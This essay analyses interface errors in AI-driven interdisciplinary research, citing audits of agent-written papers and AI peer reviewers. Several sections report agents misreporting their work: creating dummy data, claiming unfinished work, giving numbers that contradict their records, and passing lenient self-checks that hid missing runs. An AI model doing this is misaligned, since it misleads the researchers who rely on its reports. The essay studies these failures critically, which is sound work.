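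The success rate can still be lower than the formula suggests, for example if accuracy falls as the work goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models, including very large ones, made new mistakes at turn 100 more often when the history contained more errors. *World Model Science* (2026) likewise reports that agents' errors are correlated over time and form cascades.

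Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less in newer systems. But the experiment counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. Reasoning prevented the additional mistakes but did not correct the original one, so the total stayed wrong.

The other reason is that the 98% usually comes from testing each step on sound input, which leaves out the interfaces. Ten steps in a row have nine interfaces between them. If each interface is also sound with a probability of 98% (an invented figure), the chance that everything is right is

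0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68.

In the carbon example, both steps are right every time and the result is still wrong.

Testing each step separately reveals little about how often a whole chain will succeed. In a particle physics study, *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since succeeded by newer models, write the code for three stages of an analysis. Over 219 trials per stage, the success rates were 58%, 88% and 74%. If failures at each stage were independent, 38% of full analyses would succeed. But the researchers tested every stage separately, so the results don't show how the failures would overlap. If the success rates stayed the same in a real chain, the share of fully correct runs could be anywhere between 20% and 58%.

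The rates might not stay the same, though. In 15 of the failed first-stage trials, the agent created dummy data. The next stage might have run on these data without an error message and produced a result about collisions that never happened.

### One AI author compared with a human team

The best argument for AI systems is that a single author can keep conventions consistent. None of the studies above measured this directly, but it fits Lutz's finding that safety-related interface faults in spacecraft software seldom arose within a single team. If a model that writes every part resembles a single team, it should avoid many of these faults.

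The comparison weakens as the work gets longer. Agents often compress their earlier text to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* describes how this can remove a safety constraint that doesn't come up again until the agent violates it. By analogy, compression could also remove a sign convention that the model stated at the start and needs only at the end.

Models can also explain the vocabulary of every field. The closest measurements of whether they apply it are the unit experiments described earlier, in which some models failed to use information they evidently had.

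Dividing the work among agents isn't necessarily worse than having one author. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a single model reasoning step by step averaged 75.9%, while the four multi-agent systems averaged 78.5% to 80.0% even without AgentAsk. However, these tests used problems where no conventions could clash.

The main argument against AI systems is that a single author leaves no second team that might have objected. In the closest measurement, by Wang and colleagues, something flagged a problem in 29 of 95 failed runs. It was usually the agent that made the error, the agent directing it, or a tool, and another agent flagged the problem in only three runs. Separate agents therefore don't automatically behave like a second team, although the sample again excludes successful objections and the study has no human group for comparison.

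Human teams may not be much better. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) asserts that human assistants naturally notice missing information and ask about it, but doesn't measure this. The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter noticed discrepancies and raised concerns, but the spacecraft was still lost.

Singh and colleagues documented one advantage that people have over agents. A biologist who visits the website of ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, can read "No Results Posted", while an agent requesting the same data receives an empty list and a success message. The advantage comes from using the website, so a biologist who fetched the data with a script would lose it too.

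Finished prose probably also hides the places where fields meet, though this is only an argument so far. When two research groups exchange a file, it has a sender and a date, and a reviewer can ask to see it. An AI system can put the handoff into one sentence: "The factory emits 10 tonnes, which at 100 dollars per tonne costs 1,000 dollars." The climate science ends and the economics begins at the comma, but the sentence doesn't mark the change.

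## What audits of AI-written research have found

Auditors of AI-written research usually check whether a statement is true, whether the agent did the work it describes, or whether the result meets a scientist's standard. An interface error can cause any of these checks to fail, but so can an ordinary mistake. The audits therefore give only indirect evidence about interface errors, and most of the work they cover stays within one field.

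### Statements that join data and literature

Kosmos, the system that shares information between a data-analysis agent and a literature-search agent, writes reports that draw on both. Its developers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them into results of a data analysis, claims from the literature, and interpretations that combine the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on. *Kosmos* gives the results as percentages, which fit only one set of counts:

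| Kind of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The figure for interpretation comes closest to measuring how well Kosmos joins different kinds of work, because an interpretation combines the results of a data analysis with those of a literature search. In one run, Kosmos analyzed the levels of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It combined these data with published findings that recycling nucleotides saves energy in the cold, and concluded that the cooled brains were recycling them. It also ruled out that the brains were making new ones, because the levels of the raw materials and the products did not rise and fall together. But levels at one moment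 do not show how fast a cell makes something. The developers acknowledge that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive, since it needs measurements over time.

It is tempting to blame the drop to 57.9% on joining, but an interpretation can also inherit an error from its inputs. Suppose that each one needs one correct analysis and one correct claim from the literature, and that errors in the two are independent. Even with perfect joining, the accuracy would then be

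0.855 × 0.821 ≈ 0.70,

or about 13 of 19 statements. Kosmos got 11, so the difference that joining would have to explain is about two statements.

The sample is also very small. With 11 correct out of 19, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretations and all other statements is harder to dismiss as chance, which would produce one that large only about 2% of the time. However, this calculation treats the statements as independent, although they come from three reports that the developers selected as representative. Some interpretations may also have failed only because they claimed too much.

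In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited Kosmos's work in radiation biology. They reconstructed its analyses for three hypotheses and compared each claimed effect with the effects of randomly chosen genes.

| Claim by Kosmos | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells respond through the protein p53 | Correlation −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
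| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | Correlation 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| A set of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer | Ranks 248 patients somewhat better than chance | 1.7% for the ranking, 37% for the size of the effect |

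Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the 12 genes) and one false one (p53). They don't count OGT separately because it belonged to the same hypothesis as CDO1, but two of the four claims failed (OGT and p53). "False" is rather strong for the p53 claim, however, because it was tested on only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 4! = 24 orders, and two of these are perfect rankings (one rising, one falling). In an ordinary rank test, even a perfect correlation would occur by chance with a probability of 2/24, or about 8%, so four cell lines can hardly support or refute a hypothesis.

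The weakness in the p53 claim was statistical, and a statistician could have found it without knowing what p53 does. The audit is therefore better evidence of how Kosmos handles chance than of how it combines disciplines. The claim still resembles an interdisciplinary error because it links established biology to a dataset, and Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos used the biology to build a convincing story around weak data.

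### Evidence of different kinds

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents combine images, measurements and text, as experimental scientists often have to. Its 98 tasks came from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and were based on published experiments or on researchers' own projects. Each of the 13 agents paired a language model with the software that runs it. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, scored 57.38 out of 100 on average, and the weakest scored 22.12. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the work, without being told which agent had produced it. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was only 0.07 points, which is too small to show that it was the better of the two.

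Zhang and colleagues list poor integration of different kinds of evidence as one of three recurring problems. To measure nanoparticles in a microscope image, for example, an agent has to recognise the particles, mark their outlines and use the scale bar to convert pixels to nanometres. Some agents recognised the particles but then estimated their sizes by eye. Others relied on brightness alone and counted parts of the background as particles. In both cases, an agent could then calculate the average size correctly from faulty measurements.

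Another of their examples is closer to an interface error. In materials with hysteresis, the magnetisation at a given magnetic field depends on whether the field has been rising or falling, and the order of the measurements shows which. Some agents knew that hysteresis was relevant but did not use this order to separate the two directions. The resulting curve would be wrong even if every measurement and the mathematics were correct, because the agents had not carried the order over into their analysis.

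These cases are illustrations, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they don't estimate how often such failures occur. The scores can't provide that estimate either. In one published task, the agent gets electrical, chemical and structural data and five possible explanations for why some ruthenium catalysts last longer than others. Consistently choosing the right explanation earns 5 of the 100 points, while recalculating numbers earns 30 and auditing the data files earns 20. An agent could therefore lose most of its points on such a task without making any mistake in how it combined the evidence.

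### A convention missing from the documentation

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested whether it helps to give an agent the documentation of the field it works in. They set CMBAgent, the research component of the Denario system, 14 calculations with CAMB, a standard program for predicting patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Each system attempted every calculation ten times. The score, from 0 to 1, is the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve.

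| System | Produced a usable output file | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The fair comparison for the score of 0.85 is 0.15, which gives the roughly sixfold gain that Rawat and Flek report. The abstract instead uses "≈ 0 without context", which is the bare model's score. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might need the documentation less.

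When CMBAgent had no documentation, about 47% of its attempts had mostly correct settings and ran without an error but produced a substantially wrong curve. When it had documentation, it scored close to 1 on most tasks but failed almost completely on two.

One of the two failures is the clearest mismatch of conventions in any of these audits. Cosmologists describe the strength of the pattern at each angular scale ℓ by a number C_ℓ. They usually multiply it by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, which makes the curve easier to read, and CAMB returns the multiplied values unless the user sets an option called raw_cl. The task required the plain values, and in most attempts the agent did not set the option. At ℓ = 800, for instance, the factor is

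800 × 801 ÷ 2π ≈ 102,000.

Rawat and Flek report an error of about 100,000. CAMB's values were correct under its own convention, as the 10 tonnes of carbon were, but the task required a different one. Rawat and Flek say the documentation did not specify which convention to use for this quantity, so domain context, which helped a great deal in general, did not help here. The average score on this task was 0.09, but this can't be attributed to the convention alone, because every attempt also left out part of the signal.

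Rawat and Flek did define a category for errors of unit or scale, but it would miss most of them. It covers curves of the wrong size whose agreement with the correct curve, on a measure called the concordance coefficient, is above 0.8. If a curve is k times too high everywhere, this coefficient can be at most

2k ÷ (1 + k²).

For k = 2 the maximum is exactly 0.8, so a curve that is too high by a factor of two or more never enters the category. Confusing carbon with carbon dioxide (k = 44/12) would give at most 0.51. A low count in such a category would therefore be no evidence that units and conventions are free of errors.

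### Results without warnings

Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems, with five attempts at each. On all four, they rated it as failing to warn about known problems in its results. In one attempt it remarked on an oddly stretched plot but added no caveat to the estimates.

In the first problem, the agent had to fit data on exploding stars and report the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. These data cannot determine the constant unless the stars' true brightness is known independently. The agent assumed a value between 50 and 90, the data did not narrow this range, and the agent reported the result as a measurement. The middle of the range is 70, and astronomers' real measurements mostly fall between about 67 and 74, so anyone who used such a value in a later calculation would have no reason to doubt it.

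Rawat and Flek also criticise the agent for fitting the Hubble constant without permission, but the prompt in their appendix asks it to fit the constant. An ordinary user could easily make the same request. The agent's fault was failing to mention the limits of the data.

In another problem, the agent had to find the planetary mass at which the relation between mass and radius changes. The published value is 127 times the mass of the Earth, give or take 17. One attempt returned a logarithm of 4.94, which Rawat and Flek set aside as being on an inconsistent unit scale. If the logarithm is to base 10, the mass is about 87,000 Earths, which is absurd. But if it is a natural logarithm, the mass is

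e^4.94 ≈ 140 Earths,

which agrees with the published value. The paper doesn't say which logarithm the agent used, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, the agent's answer was fine, and the misfit arose between the agent's convention and the auditors'.

### Papers that do not match the work behind them

The largest of these audits, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers complete papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, were asked to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set out what a good follow-up would have to contain. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and records of the runs.

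A judge checked whether each submission described the work truthfully (integrity), had nothing missing (completeness) and met the scientist's standard (sufficiency). Only 21 of the 135 passed the integrity check, and one of those was also complete. None passed all three checks, because none fully met the scientist's standard.

| Agent's model | Integrity criteria met, on average | Papers that passed the integrity gate |
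|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did much better than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra passed almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times, while Claude Opus 5 never passed. However, Opus 5 met fewer criteria than the older Opus 4.8. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Astra passed 13 times and Sol and Opus 5.5 passed nine times each, but the other six agents still never passed.

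GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best agent, so the results call for caution. In a later check, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 submissions and ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order, but passed twice as many papers. The ranking is probably more reliable than the pass rates.

In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had never completed (a submission can fail for several reasons). Only two contained results that the agent had typed directly into the program. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judgments and lists some typical cases. One paper claims 400 rounds of training where the records show 320, and another claims ten repetitions where the agent ran nine. Either number would be a reasonable choice for an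 experiment, but the paper and the experiment disagree. Such errors lie between two parts of the same study, and both parts usually belong to the same field.

Agents often checked their work in ways that could not reveal such faults. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings each, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. Its completeness check used the launch program's list of runs, which nobody had compared with the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

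*Into the Unknown* contains a mismatch of this kind. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol in one passage as the only agent to pass the integrity check, but its main table lists three that passed. The passage discusses a figure captioned as covering 105 submissions, or 15 from each of seven agents. The researchers therefore probably wrote the passage before they added the last two agents, and it may well have been correct for the earlier data.

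### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

An unsupported number in an AI-written paper may be one the agent took from the wrong place in its files rather than one it invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand against the agents' files. Of these, 211 were results and most of the rest were settings. They could trace 158 of the results to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the share of untraceable results that appeared as the value of something else is 81%.

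| Number | In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | The error of the proposed method | A standard deviation, from a different run |
| 0.9992 | The accuracy of the proposed method | The accuracy of the baseline it competes with |
| 1.57 | A factor by which the cost increases | A time in seconds |
| 0.1000 | An experimental result | A configuration setting |

This looks a lot like an interface error. The file gives 0.9992 as the baseline's accuracy, but the sentence should give the proposed method's accuracy, for which 0.9992 is also a plausible value. In contract notation, G₁ ⊆ A₂ is false even though the value is correct in the file. Searching the files for the number wouldn't reveal the error, because the number is there. In the samples of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

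These errors differ from the carbon example in two ways. The files usually stated what the number was, so the agent had that information but left it out or got it wrong when writing the sentence, and no second field was involved. This counts somewhat against the hope that a single AI author will keep things consistent, because these agents mixed up values they had produced and named themselves.

However, the share of 81% is less secure than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched the files for numbers that they had deliberately made slightly wrong, such as 0.4590 instead of 0.4583, and 88% of these matched something. The files are so large that nearly any short number occurs in them by chance. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, one would therefore expect about

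0.88 × 53 ≈ 47

of them to turn up somewhere in the files anyway, which is the number that did. This is only a rough comparison, because the altered numbers lay close to real results and an invented one might not. Some matches are also too specific to be accidents, such as the accuracy of the very baseline that the paper discusses. Misattribution clearly happens, but the data can't show that it is four times as common as invention. The 1.57 seconds might be a coincidence.

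Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to improve on a plain search. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the label of the matching entry in the files, and certifies the number only if the words overlap enough and slightly altered numbers would not score as well. Of 85 numbers it certified in the labelled samples, 78 were traceable. It fails to certify many sound numbers, so an uncertified number is not evidence of an error.

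Across 99 submissions, the program certified 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those reported by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 14% certified, although the judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked at only a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly.

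### The rate that no audit gives

None of these six audits measures how often errors occur between disciplines, separately from errors within them. A proper rate would be a fraction:

handoffs between fields where both parts are correct but do not fit ÷ all handoffs between fields where both parts are correct

The audits supply neither number. They count statements, criteria or points, and most don't check whether the parts on either side of a failure were sound. The figures for the 19 interpretations from Kosmos come closest. Eight of the interpretations were inaccurate, but the published figures don't show how many of those were interface errors, and it could be all or none. An inaccurate interpretation can count as an interface error only if the analysis and the literature behind it were both sound, so someone would have to check both for each of the eight.

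The data from *Into the Unknown* might allow a first attempt to look for errors between disciplines, since the submissions and their files are public. One of its 15 tasks is to simulate waves in a plasma on a quantum chip, which needs both plasma physics and quantum computing. A specialist from each field could judge one side of every handoff in the nine submissions for that task, and the two could then check together whether the sides fit. Nine submissions on one topic would be a very small sample, and the specialists could only use the handoffs where they found both sides correct.

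## What specialist reviewers and AI reviewers miss

The audits give no rate for errors between disciplines, so this example uses invented figures. A study has five consecutive parts, each from a different field, with four handoffs between them. Each part and each handoff independently has a 5% chance of a fault. The chance of no faults is 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so without review about 37% of such studies would contain at least one fault.

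Now give each part to a specialist who finds every fault in it. The handoffs stay as they were, which leaves

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

Even perfect specialists only halve the risk. Suppose instead that the reviewers catch only 90% of the faults in the parts, but also look at the handoffs and catch half of the faults there. The remaining risk is

1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.975⁴ ≈ 12%.

These reviewers would already match the perfect specialists if they caught about one handoff fault in eight.

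The result depends on handoffs failing about as often as parts. If each handoff had only a 1% chance of a fault, the perfect specialists would leave a 3.9% chance of a fault and the less thorough reviewers 4.4%, so concentrating on the parts would be slightly better.

Checking the four handoffs may not be enough either, because parts that exchange no values directly can still depend on the same assumption. The first and fifth parts, for example, might use different population forecasts. Five parts form 10 pairs, six of which have no direct handoff. If each of those six has a 1% chance of such a clash, the risk that remains with perfect specialists rises from 18.5% to 23%.

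### How referees divide a paper

A journal can send an interdisciplinary paper to a referee from each field, but this doesn't make any of them responsible for checking that the parts fit together. If the paper puts a price on carbon emissions, the climate scientist might reasonably check only the tonnes and the economist only the price.

Some evidence suggests that referees' comments overlap little. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them from Nature Communications. Only 25.8% of one referee's criticisms matched a criticism in another referee's review of the same paper. For 43.8% of criticisms, the other referee criticised the same part of the paper, whether or not for the same reason.

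This would fit a division of labour by specialty, but referees with the same training might also notice different things. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions independently. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, although everyone worked in or near one field. The overlap figures also can't show whether a referee noticed something odd outside their field and left it to a colleague.

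They do allow a rough estimate of what a panel misses. If all problems were equally easy to notice and referees worked independently, an overlap of 25.8% would mean that each referee finds about 26% of the problems. Three referees would then find

1 − 0.742³ ≈ 59%.

The true share is probably lower, because easy problems produce most of the overlap and the hard ones may escape everyone. An error that belongs to no referee's field is likely to be one of the hard ones. (Many criticisms are also requests for more work, not errors, so the estimate applies to "things worth saying" about a paper.)

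Specialists can also overlook a mismatch within their own field. Scientific American describes a dispute over a cosmology paper in Nature that reported huge alignments of galaxy filaments. A critic, Sawala, says that the authors used the wrong distances and did not scale them for the expansion of the universe. After correcting these errors, he finds nothing unusual in the data. Francesco Sylos Labini, one of the authors, objects that Sawala analysed how patchy the filaments are rather than how they are oriented. Sawala replies that the mistakes matter in either case. If Sawala is right, the referees missed a confusion between definitions of distance, a basic matter in cosmology.

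### Checking AI output outside one's own field

Often a single researcher covers two fields and uses AI for the less familiar one. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 such researchers for one to two weeks in 2025. The participants used ChatGPT in its ordinary mode and in Deep Research mode, which searches widely and writes a report with citations. Twelve reported high confidence in their main field, but only four in their second.

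One participant, a computer scientist working on a problem in virology, described themselves as "not a good verifier of the area". Hayati and colleagues call this the expertise paradox, because the output was hardest to verify where the researchers needed it most. Participants examined answers more critically in their main fields than in their second fields, where they valued quick access to terminology and background.

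A few of the cases involve actual handoffs between disciplines. An organic chemist asked Deep Research to explain one of her results from the standpoint of cell biology, and used the explanation in the discussion section of her manuscript. The explanation may well have been correct, but it came from a field she knew less well than the one her paper was about. A nutrition scientist had to repeat an analysis because the version of a software package had affected her results. She also said that she learned of a gap in her knowledge of such packages only when a collaborator got "super angry" with her. This form of review was unpleasant but effective, and a researcher who replaces the collaborator with a chatbot loses it.

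The study doesn't show how many errors the participants accepted, because they judged for themselves whether each session had succeeded and nobody checked the answers independently. Their low confidence is slightly reassuring, because people who know they can't judge an answer may ask someone who can. But several participants had no such person nearby.

In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, a physicist describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation, which produced a paper after two weeks and more than 110 drafts. He found the model sloppy enough that expertise in the field was essential to judge its accuracy. A paper that spans two fields would need a supervisor with expertise in both, or two supervisors who talk to each other.

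### The black plastic utensils

In 2024, a widely reported study measured flame retardants in black plastic household goods and estimated how much of one of them a person might take in from kitchen utensils. The estimate was 34,700 nanograms a day. To judge whether that is dangerous, the researchers compared it with a safety threshold of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For an adult who weighs 60 kg, the threshold is

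7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day,

but the paper gave it as 42,000. The estimated intake therefore appeared to be 83% of the threshold when it was really about 8%. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University in Canada, pointed out the missing zero.

The chemical measurements were unaffected, and the mistake was a wrong multiplication at the point where chemistry meets toxicology. It wasn't strictly an interface error, because the intake and the threshold per kilogram both had the right meaning and units. Anyone with a calculator could have found it, so reviewers can evidently miss an error where two fields meet even when finding it requires no knowledge of either.

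The case gave its name to the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI models to look for errors in papers. In *ai checks papers for errors*, the blogger lennxa quotes a press report that says checking a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars. The system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. The project's founder, Steve Newman, said the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the alleged errors.

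lennxa considers the 10% a fairly small problem, which is true if it is a share of the alleged errors: out of 100, 90 would be real. But it could be much worse if it were a share of the sound papers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the system finds them all, but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 980. The experts would then receive 118 papers, and 98 of them would be fine. The wording of the report favours the first reading.

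Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, propose using models as quality checkers. They worry that having models write full reviews would encourage irresponsible use and attempts at manipulation.

### How many known errors AI reviewers find

Language models seem well suited to reviewing interdisciplinary papers, because a single model has been trained on textbooks from every field involved. Researchers test how well models review by giving them papers with known errors. The results vary so much that a single figure would be misleading.

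*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 real errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, in 83 published papers. No model found more than about 21% of them. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one deliberately inserted error each, and its own system, built on a small model, did best, finding 27%. Many of the errors it missed were inconsistent numbers. It noted some others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

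In *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (roughly, "Large language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies"), the Russian journalist Гоменюк (2026) reports on a study of 15 models. On average, they found between 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 94% and GPT-6 Luna with 86%.

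Newer models surely explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. The clinical papers contained 14 known types of methodological error, and trial reports follow strict conventions about what to include. A model that knows the usual faults of a trial can check for each one, but there is no such list for interdisciplinary papers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also did the scoring, which may have favoured a model from the same company, although they used a fixed answer key and did not know whose reviews they were reading. The human figure appears to come from an earlier study of 607 reviewers, not from people who worked alongside the models.

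*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. This finding comes without a percentage, but it may be the most relevant one for interface errors, because they are often omissions. In the carbon calculation, for example, a reviewer would have to notice a missing conversion.

None of these tests was designed around papers in which both parts are right but don't fit together, so a model that finds 99% of the faults in clinical trials might find most interface errors or hardly any.

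Limiting the number of comments a reviewer may make can also exclude useful criticism. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that measures how many of the referees' best criticisms an AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of them when it could make at most five comments, and 42% when it could make fifteen. An AI judge rated about 94% to 95% of its comments as good in both cases, so the additional comments were still useful. A journal that asks for a short review may therefore miss a comment about the handoff between disciplines.

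### False alarms

A reviewer that questioned every unit, definition and assumption would find nearly every interface error, but its many mistaken criticisms would make it useless. The accuracy of AI reviewers' criticisms therefore matters as much as how many errors they find. Kim and colleagues asked scientists from the relevant subfields to judge the accuracy of criticisms made by three models, all since superseded, and by the best-rated and worst-rated human referees of each paper.

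| Reviewer | Criticisms that were wrong or unclear | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated referee | 7.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated referee | 20.9% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best referee but spent fewer comments on trivial matters. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee in the last column is statistically significant. The first column is less precise than it looks, because pairs of scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness in 14% of cases.

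*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports lower rates under a stricter definition, counting only comments that a panel judged clearly false, on papers without planted errors. On 15 astrophysics papers, the rate was below 9% for every system except two with openly available models. On 15 machine-learning papers, it was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

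The percentage of false comments can rise even when their number falls. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 comments on the machine-learning papers, 12 of them false (9%). With a more structured prompt, it made 69, 9 of them false (13%). The percentage rose because the structured prompt removed many general remarks, which are rarely wrong. The structured prompt is still better for someone who has to check the comments, because it produced 0.6 false comments per paper instead of 0.8.

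Individual researchers can get much better results than these averages. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen papers in areas of mathematics that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. This is a small sample. Even if only 55% of the AI's flags were right, all five would be right about 5% of the time. Mathematics also suits such checking unusually well, because a proof either works or it doesn't, and he could settle each case without consulting specialists in another field.

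Reviewers may also dismiss a correct flag because it contradicts a reference source they trust. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the theoretical chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that results from his AI model kept differing from the boiling points in a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original literature and found that the database was wrong. Some inaccurate measurements had passed from century-old studies into modern reference works.

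The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues left 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 of them, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for omitting information needed to reproduce its analysis. The specialist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaboration keeps such material internally. Training on textbooks may not give a model knowledge of such unwritten conventions.

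In another 37 comments, a model claimed that information was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China used pollution data from climate models without correcting their known bias. Bias correction is a very good thing to ask about at a handoff, but the paper described it in an equation and several lines of text.

The models did well at comparing parts of the same work. Scientists praised them in 28 comments for reading the submitted code and in another 15 for checking whether sections agreed with each other. One specialist said they don't regularly read the code themselves because it takes too long. AI reviewers may already be more diligent than people at checking handoffs between disciplines when both sides are included in the work.

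### The dispute over 872 "major errors"

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors (872 exactly) in published physics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of these are the AI's own mistakes.

The announcement mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but according to Durrett most only went through a search for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 major errors come from a closer look at 659 papers, about 1.3 per paper, and 200 of those papers were chosen because they were the most cited.

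The first error on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how the metal content of galaxies has changed over time. Astronomers infer this content from a galaxy's light with a formula called a calibration, and different calibrations can give different values for the same galaxy. The AI claimed that the paper's simulations agree with observations only because the paper mixes calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

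Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, judged that this apparent clash of conventions was not an error. He thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's proposed correction also relied too heavily on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticise the original claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

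Torrey looked at only a few of the alleged errors, in papers he already knew, so his verdicts don't give a false-alarm rate for the whole list. At the rates in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, fewer than 80 of the 872 alleged errors would be clearly false. The real number could easily be higher, because a list of major errors in famous papers selects for the most surprising flags, which are more likely to be wrong.

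A similar audit in economics at least separated errors from disagreements. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted review of 138 papers by the inequality researchers Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. It listed 53 major defects and 94 major "contested choices". Zucman called it an "AI hit job", and the auditors did not publish their code or data. Still, the "contested choices" category is useful, and the mixed calibrations would probably have fitted it better than the defects category.

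### When writer and reviewer are similar models

A second model can catch a first model's error only if it doesn't make the same one. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from two human referees.

The sixfold gap is partly due to the AI reviewers' shorter lists, which averaged about four criticisms each, compared with about nine for the referees. If two lists of four are identical, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 25%. For two identical lists of nine, only 9 of 81 pairs match, or 11%. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still overlapped nearly three times as much as the referees.

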